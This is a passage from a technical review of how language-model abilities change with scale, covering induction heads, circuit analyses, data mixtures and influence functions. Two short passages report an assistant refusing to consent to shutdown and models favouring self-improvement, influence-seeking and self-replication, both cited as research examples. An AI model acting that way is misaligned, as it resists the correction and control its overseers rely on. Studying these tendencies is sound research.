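The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form this circuit. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, researchers can detect induction heads by showing the model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention each head gives to the correct position. This copying can also repeat errors in the prompt.

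Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much these heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much a model's predictions improve when it has more text to read. They followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

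One-layer models formed no induction heads and developed little in-context learning. Ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. The team also made induction heads possible in one-layer models by changing the design so that a head could match the token before each position without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning. Together, these results come close to showing that induction heads explain the gain in in-context learning from one layer to two.

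Induction heads do not explain why a 13-billion-parameter model does better than a small one with several layers. After the jump early in training, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stayed at about 0.4 across model sizes, so on this measure there was no further gain to explain. The measure may hide some improvement, because a better model already has a lower loss on the 50th token, and cutting a low loss by another 0.4 is probably harder. The evidence is also weaker for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in them and had only 15 saved versions of each to check whether the heads formed at the same time as the jump.

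Induction heads in large models may do more than copy exact tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lists in which each line combined two kinds of word, such as a month and an animal, and ended with a number labeling that combination. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines in the right category. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they meet the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads apply the usual matching mechanism to more abstract information from earlier layers. If so, performance on a task could improve with size because induction heads receive better inputs, even if the heads work the same way as before.

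### Function-vector heads

In a narrower sense, in-context learning means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then end with "tall". The model can't answer by copying an earlier token, because "short" hasn't appeared. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that some heads produce a vector that represents the task, called a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

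Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, which made the examples useless, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is how much this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.

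The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation between the scores could make induction heads look more important than they are, so they also ablated the top heads of each kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact.

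On 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, removing function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

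The evidence only partly supports function-vector heads as an explanation for gains with size. Their scores were very low in the 70-million-parameter model, and larger models depended on them more, but the scores showed no clear trend with size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also scored low, while the Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters scored highest. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the number of dimensions per head may matter, since those two Pythia models have 256 and 128 respectively, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size.

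The widening gap may also have simpler causes. A model that does better on the tasks has more accuracy to lose. The smallest model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024.

In Pythia's saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens and function-vector heads after about 34 billion. Many function-vector heads had scored high for induction earlier in training, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. One could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

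### Choosing the right letter in Chinchilla

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must both know the answer and be able to give the letter beside it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored three models from the Chinchilla family on MMLU in two ways, first by comparing the probabilities of the four letters and then by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts.

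| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model contained a little information about the answers but couldn't choose the right letter. In a separate test that required no factual knowledge, only the largest model did better than chance at picking the option that contained a given token. Picking the correct option looks like an ability that appears with size, which makes it a good case for circuit analysis.

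The team looked for components of the 70-billion-parameter model that directly raised the logit of the correct letter, using six MMLU topics on which the model does well. They found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then recorded the outputs of all 45 on one question and substituted them into a run on another question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the first question's letter, so these components largely determine its choice.

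Two groups of heads seem mainly responsible for selecting the answer. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the correct answer and bring in information about it. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label, such as C, and copy it. They find the label by comparing a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from each label (the key). Lieberum and colleagues reduced these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions.

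Lieberum and colleagues expected the three dimensions to represent an item's place in a list, whatever its label, but this was only partly true. With random capital letters instead of A to D, the reduced vectors recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did badly even without intervention, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The circuit is therefore partly specialised for the usual format. They suggest that the ability appears only at a large size because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, which fits Huang and colleagues' account of rare tasks.

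This circuit comes from the largest model whose circuits are described here and accompanies the clearest gain on a practical test, but it doesn't fully explain that gain. The researchers scored the two smaller models without examining their circuits. Those models may lack correct-letter heads, or they may have the heads but fail to supply them with the right information. The researchers also tested no model between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether the heads strengthen as the score rises. Accuracy measured by answer text rose from 32% to 65%, so much of the improvement came from knowing more answers, and these heads don't provide that knowledge.

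### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using versions saved throughout training. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each saved version of each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

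For indirect object identification, the circuit works as follows:

1. Induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

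Tigges and colleagues checked whether each model used this algorithm by measuring how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed fairly stable across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and after the circuit formed during training. The one clear difference was that the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads.

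Individual heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, yet performance on the task did not collapse. Late in training, the main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11"), lost that function while a head in another layer took it up. Larger models generally kept the same components in their circuits for longer.

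Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.90 for completing years, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns. These figures are uncertain because Pythia has only six sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Larger models also usually have more components for the search to include.

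The important heads appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes, with name movers forming between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues relate this to the quantization model, since all Pythia models train on the same text and so encounter each skill equally often. Random seeds also seem to make little difference to when heads form, at least in very small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in different runs of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

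These results are good evidence that what researchers learn from a small model can apply to a larger one, at least for simple tasks in one model family. But they can't explain gains with size, because Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can do, and every model except the smallest finished with about the same performance. The 70-million-parameter model didn't learn to identify indirect objects, so the team left it out of their analysis of the algorithm. The 160-million-parameter model did learn the task, so checking which steps the smaller model lacked would have directly tested whether the circuit explains the gain.

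### Different circuits with the same function

Before comparing circuits across model sizes, researchers need to know how much circuits vary within one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this with a task that suits induction heads. Each sequence contains five random tokens, a target token and ten other tokens, then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict the target. They used words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a control mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

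| Pythia model | Possible edges | Share of edges in the circuit | Edges in the circuit | Circuit edges common to all five conditions | Overlap between repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 73.7% | 0.80 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 50.7% | 0.59 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 36.4% | 0.45 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 38.9% | 0.48 |
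| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 27.2% | 0.39 |

The last column gives the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this overlap was only 39% even for two searches on the same kind of input. Yet each circuit worked almost as well on the data used to find the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Models have several routes to the same result, and small differences in the input can determine which route ACDC keeps.

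The method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall it from a memorised table. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. In the word-frequency comparison, the circuits looked different but showed no reliable sign of computing anything different. Most of the heads that carried out induction were in the shared core, including all 25 in the largest model. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change.

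### Why model identity confounds comparisons across sizes

In the table above, models whose circuits include a larger share of all edges also have more edges in common between conditions. The relationship seems strong, with a correlation of 0.96 when Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled the circuits from all five models, but within single models the correlation averaged 0.01.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. The five models differ in both quantities, so pooling them produces a nearly straight line, but within one model, larger circuits don't tend to have more edges in common. The 0.96 therefore depends on differences between five models, and adding more circuits from the same models can't make it stronger evidence about size. Simpson's paradox also appeared in 47 of the 80 comparisons between a circuit's structure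 and its performance.

Differences between models explained 92.3% of the variance in measures of how well circuits worked, while word frequency explained only 3.4%. The 92.3% cannot be attributed to parameter count alone, because the models also differ in basic ability and shape, and five models are too few to separate these effects. The smallest model got 30% to 67% of the copying problems right, depending on word frequency, while the others got at least 92.9%. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this difference in basic ability is the main cause of the variance between models. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter model, so it has only about an eighth as many possible edges. Its circuits worked much like those of the 160-million-parameter model, which has a similar number of edges.

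The same problem affects any study that plots a head's strength against a task score for a handful of models. Even the claim that circuits grow with model size depends on the measure used. In the copying task, the 1-billion-parameter model's circuit has fewer edges than the 160-million-parameter model's.

Measurement errors can also change with model size. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component, including edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions, this lenient test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Using it to compare models could make circuits in large models look much more complete than they are.

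Some developers hope to avoid these difficulties by designing models that are easier to analyse. Guide Labs claims in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that four measures of interpretability improve with training compute in its own models, which it trains to represent a fixed list of more than 33,000 labeled concepts. The claim covers only those models and how clearly they represent concepts, not why their task scores improve.

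For ordinary models, researchers can reduce the confound by comparing models that have the same size and shape but different abilities. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models of the same size succeeded or failed depending on the random seed. If a circuit appeared only in the successful runs, and disabling it removed the ability, size and shape could not explain the difference in ability. Researchers could then check whether larger models succeed more often because they form that circuit more often.

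## How training data changes what extra size improves

Models of the same size and shape can also differ because they trained on different text. The text affects how much extra size improves each skill, so a larger model may gain a lot on one skill and little on another. The aggregate law doesn't account for these differences and gives a single best split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether that split is best for every skill.

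### Skills that need parameters and skills that need data

The study used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. The largest is about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute budget. At each budget, the team trained models of several sizes, ranging overall from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and gave each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At the smallest budget, doubling a model's size from 100 million to 200 million parameters halves its training data from 10 billion to 5 billion tokens.

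Plotting loss against model size at a fixed compute budget gives an equal-compute curve, which is roughly U-shaped. Loss rises on the left because the models have too few parameters, and on the right because they are trained on too little text. Roberts and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its lowest point as the optimal size for that budget.

They did this for 19 datasets that test either knowledge or code. The knowledge questions came without a supporting passage, so a model had to answer from memory. For both types, the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer. They formed their hypothesis on about half of the datasets and checked it on the rest. The best model was larger than the aggregate optimum and trained on fewer tokens for every knowledge dataset, but smaller and trained on more tokens for every code dataset. The aggregate optimum came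 from Meta's published fit for Llama 3, which used different validation text, so it is uncertain how far the best models were from it. The contrast between knowledge and code doesn't depend on this baseline, because both sets of curves come from the same models.

One way to understand the contrast is to give each skill its own constants in the aggregate law, A for the size term and B for the data term. The optimal size is then proportional to (A/B)^(1/(a+b)). With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, a skill whose A/B ratio is a third higher has an optimal size about 50% larger. This is only an illustration, because Roberts and colleagues found that this kind of formula fitted single tests poorly and so used parabolas instead.

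The contrast might simply reflect the training mixture, in which about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and 20% contained code. To test this, the team varied code from about 11% to over 80% and factual text from 22% to 85% at the smallest compute budget, training 16 models on each mixture. More text relevant to a skill lowered the loss on that skill and raised the optimal model size for it, probably because fewer tokens then supply enough examples, so more of the compute can go to parameters.

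Knowledge questions still needed a larger model than code did when each type of data made up the same share of its training mixture, and the optimal model size for knowledge rose faster as that share grew. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so memorising them takes more capacity. The gap was wider for code tests that used only Python than for those that included less common programming languages. This fits their idea, but the study wasn't designed to check it.

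The estimated optimal size also depended on the validation text. Loss on FineWeb, which is general web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its educational pages, followed the knowledge tests, while loss on The Stack, a collection of code, followed the code tests. With some mixtures, measuring loss on web text instead of code raised the estimated optimal size by almost 50%. With the usual mixture, the difference was over 30% at the smallest budget and still over 10% at the three largest.

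Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model 1.5 times the optimal size, trained on fewer tokens to keep compute the same, has only about 1% more excess loss than the best model. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that skills depend on size to different degrees than as a warning about wasted compute.

The study also uses code as a stand-in for reasoning, because reasoning is hard to define. The loss on a reference solution doesn't show whether a model could write a working program, and predicting code partly depends on remembering the names of functions and libraries. Other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. The labels on the training text are also coarse, because the team assigned them by source. A page from a source labeled as factual may contain arguments and worked calculations.

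### Facts that a small model misses altogether

In these experiments, the best size for a skill moved gradually as the mixture changed. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also go abruptly from learning almost nothing from part of its mixture to learning most of it.

The models had the Pythia architecture and were trained on a mix of FineWeb-Edu and biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and its wording changed every time it appeared. To test a fact, the model was given the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and had to complete it with the exact answer.

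In the first experiment, 320,000 biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training text, and the models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each share, accuracy stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then climbed quickly above 60%. This size was smaller when the share was higher. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the model size fixed and raised the share. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of them at a share of 30% but answered 80% of the questions correctly at 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. Validation loss also changed abruptly, so exact-match scoring did not cause the jumps.

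Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model trained for 16 times as long went through each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost nothing. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies alone, 1,000 presentations of each fact were enough, so the web text must have prevented the learning.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Let M be the model's capacity in bits, r the biographies' share of the mixture, and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the average loss by r × p. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, using that bit for web text lowers the average loss by

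(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

In a small model, the second quantity is larger, so the lowest average loss comes from spending nothing on the biographies. The value of another bit for web text falls as the model grows, and eventually it drops below r × p. Each bit about the biographies is worth as much as the last, so all further capacity goes to them until the model has stored them all. For facts that make up a small part of the text, the lowest frequency at which a model learns them is then proportional to

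1/M^(α+1)

The quantization model gives a formula of the same form for the rarest quantum a model can learn. To test the prediction, the team used a training mixture in which 10,000 biographies made up only 1% of the text and appeared at a wide range of frequencies. The exponent predicted from loss on web text was 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. At the measured value, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts slightly less than half as common, and learning a fact a tenth as common takes about 7.4 times the parameters.

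The jump was sharp because all the biographies were equally common and reached the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency, so models would acquire them a few at a time as size increased. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that mixed collections such as Wikipedia may show no visible jump. But they found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families reliably answered questions about less popular subjects, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The theory assumes that training makes the best use of the available capacity. It therefore leaves out the overwriting of rare tasks during training, which could raise the threshold further.

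The theory implies that removing some facts can increase the number a model learns. When the researchers discarded a random half of the 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy over the whole set rose from almost zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often and was now above the threshold. Keeping 56% of them worked slightly better, but keeping 62.5% brought accuracy back to near zero. Stating facts more briefly also lets each one appear more often in the same number of tokens. For real Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries totaling 30% of the original text's length led the model to learn about 20 times as many facts.

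### The curve that relates one loss to another

Developers also want to know how much an improvement on ordinary text is worth on a particular test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this relation in more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They fitted curves of the form

L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text is the loss on ordinary text and L_test is the loss on a test's correct answers. The two E values are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

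The researchers changed one feature of training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a great deal. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or replacing the Llama transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, usually made little difference. Model size, input length and the usual optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. The training text therefore determines which curve a model is on, and making the model larger moves it further along that curve.

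The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The first column of losses is an average over five collections of ordinary text, and the last is an average over five tests, including the two shown.

| Training text | Design | Ordinary text | HellaSwag | MMLU | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
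| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on the tests differ by 0.74. MMLU accounts for more than four fifths of that gap, plausibly because it consists of exam questions and FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages. On HellaSwag, the C4 model is slightly better. An average curve can therefore hide that training data affects some tests much more than others, or even affects them in opposite directions.

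These results are strong evidence about the effect of training text but weaker evidence that size never matters, because the team trained its own main models at about 420 million parameters and took the larger ones from other developers. In earlier experiments, larger OLMo models did better on a rare invented task than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text, and Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalised better at the same loss. A curve fitted to common tests could easily miss such differences.

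### Which kinds of text gain fastest

To compare how fast models improve on different kinds of text, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured the gap between two kinds as a ratio of losses. If each loss falls as a power of compute F, then so does the ratio:

G(F) = γ × F^Δ

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δ means the gap is narrowing.

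They trained 85 models each on Common Pile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web text), and Nemotron-CC (web text mixed with rewritten versions of it), using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations per model. Most of their comparisons changed model size and training tokens together, so they measure the effect of compute rather than of size alone.

On MMLU, the gap in loss between subject areas narrowed as compute increased. In models trained on Nemotron-CC, loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the full range of compute, while loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, or by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Held and colleagues describe this as convergence towards parity, but with another tenfold increase the fitted formula would give a ratio of about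 0.92, making the humanities the easier area. Larger models would have to be tested to find out whether the gap closes for good or reverses.

Part of the convergence may also come from the test format. The researchers scored the full text of the correct option together with its letter, because scale explained 61% of the variation with this method and only 28% with the letter alone. The options appear in the prompt, so a model that learns to copy them will improve on every subject. This could narrow the gaps without any new knowledge of the humanities.

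Extra compute improved performance on some varieties of English more than others. Held and colleagues compared each variety with American English, using written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples each country's English in the same way. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English, hardly changed for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. Performance on all of them improved in absolute terms. Across ten varieties, the rate of relative improvement correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the estimated number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was compiled. The number of speakers is only a rough stand-in for how much of each variety the training text contained.

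The rarer varieties fell behind even though larger models are supposed to be better at learning rare things. This may be because models of this size still use extra capacity for more common features of the language, so the features specific to Nigerian English remain below the threshold for being learned. If so, the gap would start to narrow at some size larger than the study tested.

The study also changed size and data separately. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens showed much the same shifts between varieties, though the paper gives that number as 10 billion in one place and about 500 million in another. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens lowered the loss on all varieties but left the gaps between them unchanged. If this is right, size and data do not move a model along exactly the same loss-to-loss curve, contrary to the simplest reading of Mayilvahanan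 and colleagues. A shift of less than 1% per tenfold increase would be invisible in most of their plots, however, so the two studies can still be compatible.

A third comparison used questions about AI behaviour that Anthropic had generated with language models. With more compute, models gave more probability to answers favouring self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. The probability of answers favouring scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell by up to 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. These models had only learned to continue text, so the probabilities are poor evidence of how an AI system built from them would act.

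### Tracing a prediction to training documents

These comparisons are all between whole collections of text. To find out which documents a particular ability depends on, researchers could remove a document, retrain the model and measure the difference, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate that difference from a single trained model.

Suppose that f is the log probability the model gives to a certain answer, and z is a training document. The influence of z on f is

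−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) determines the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the curvature matrix of the average training loss, shows how far they would move before the gradient from the rest of the training text balanced the document's. The product with ∇f then gives the effect of that movement on the answer.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the document's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4 and the answer's gradient is 3. The influence is then −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. A positive number means giving the document slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

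For a large model, H is far too big to compute. With 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation possible at that size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and assumes that the inputs within each layer are unrelated to the gradients. They also counted only the feed-forward parameters and searched only a fraction of the training text.

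A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the parameters close to their final values. The result describes a small adjustment to the finished model, which may differ from what training without the document would have produced. They warn that it probably misses larger changes, such as a circuit forming. Induction heads, for example, form early in training, so a small adjustment at the end can't show which documents made them form.

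### Influential documents in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, replying that it would like to continue existing. For the smaller model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the larger model, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but were related to its theme. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

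They found the same trend towards more abstract matches in mathematics, in programming and across languages. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which is evidence that the models weren't mostly repeating a few memorised texts. But even in the large models, a passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

This comparison is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on how larger and smaller models use their training text differently. It could help explain why rare skills benefit from size, since a model that learns from thematically related passages has more examples to learn from. However, the comparison only shows which passages affect an answer. It doesn't show whether the change improved any test score.

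In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to mathematical reasoning. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million pieces of training text by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

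If a model solved these problems by recalling answers, documents containing those answers should rank highly. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, it almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained it. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers in the same way. Many of these documents showed how to calculate a slope with a formula or code. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure from many documents and apply it to new numbers.

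The drop from 55% to 30% would fit the trend towards more abstract influence in larger models, but the evidence is weak. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training text, so they may have missed the most influential document for a question. The researchers also applied the label "procedural" by reading the top documents, and the label is coarse. A page of code that computes a slope also contains variable names, comments and general programming conventions, and the ranking doesn't show which part of the page mattered.

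Training a model on different documents gives stronger evidence that a procedure comes from them. In a collection of mathematical web pages, Gu and colleagues replaced every document that contained the word "slope" with worked slope problems, then mixed the collection with web text. Small Pythia models learned to solve new slope problems, but only above a threshold in model size and in the collection's share of the mixture. Varied examples of a procedure can therefore produce the skill, but a small model may still fail to learn it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short first stage of training on abstract, structured data improves later learning from language, code and mathematics. Its data are artificial exercises, however, so the result doesn't test whether the web documents that Ruis and colleagues identified have the effect they describe.

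### Checking influence estimates by retraining

Few studies have checked influence estimates by training a model without the documents in question. Ruis and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the documents with the highest estimated influence and repeating the fine-tuning lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. It also lowered accuracy more than removing documents whose gradients resembled those of the test questions. But fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining and changes the model less, so influence estimates may be more accurate for fine-tuning.

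In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to unavoidable errors in approximating the H⁻¹ term and to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their most serious objection is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, a better approximation of H would not solve the problem.

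*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used a related method, TRAK, to predict how an image classifier's losses would change if it were trained on different random subsets of its data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the predictions were also weak, with a rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the results from retrained classifiers. Part of the error is unavoidable, because two training runs on the same data also give slightly different results. Rankings of influential documents are therefore better used to suggest which documents produced an ability than to prove it.

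### Whether small models reveal what data will do in large ones

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers usually test training data on a small proxy model and assume that a large model would respond the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption by training language models of different sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each of ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from automatic methods for selecting useful text. The researchers then checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss on a test did the same for the largest model.

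Proxy models with 57 million parameters gave losses that correlated highly with those of the largest model, which had 760 million, although they used only 1/175 of its training compute. A proxy could be informative even when its accuracy was no better than guessing, because its loss on the correct answers still changed with the data. The weakest results came from the smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Researchers also used proxies to choose training text for the largest model. The chosen text clearly beat a random selection, and the advantage began to shrink only when the proxy used about a quarter of the largest model's compute.

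A high correlation means that the datasets rank in a similar order for small and large models, but a change in the data may still help one size more than the other. The correlations also come from only ten datasets, and the largest model is small by current standards.

Gu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their thresholds, warning that results from a small model may give almost no information about the value of a specialised dataset. The two studies changed the data in different ways. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced the whole training set, so even their smallest model was trained on a lot of the text they were testing. The thresholds appear when the relevant facts make up a small part of the training mixture, and a small model does best by not learning them. The poor results on TriviaQA fit this explanation, because the benchmark tests knowledge of many separate facts.

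This matters for real training sets, where specialised sources are often tiny. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens, according to Gu and colleagues. Tests on a small proxy model could correctly find that web text is a better basis for a general model than code, yet wrongly make adding Wikipedia look useless. Making the facts more common in the proxy's training text might help. Based on the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a proxy a tenth the size of the final model would learn the same facts only if each fact made up about 14 times as large a share of its training text as of the final model's.

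## Why larger models do worse on some tasks

A small proxy model can lack an ability that the large model will have, but on some tasks the small model scores higher. This is called inverse scaling, and it conflicts with the simplest version of the quantization model.

Most of the well-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Entrants submitted a task of at least 300 examples and showed how scores changed across OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win because of a quirk in one model family. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a first or second prize. Human annotators agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so wrong labels don't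 explain the declines.

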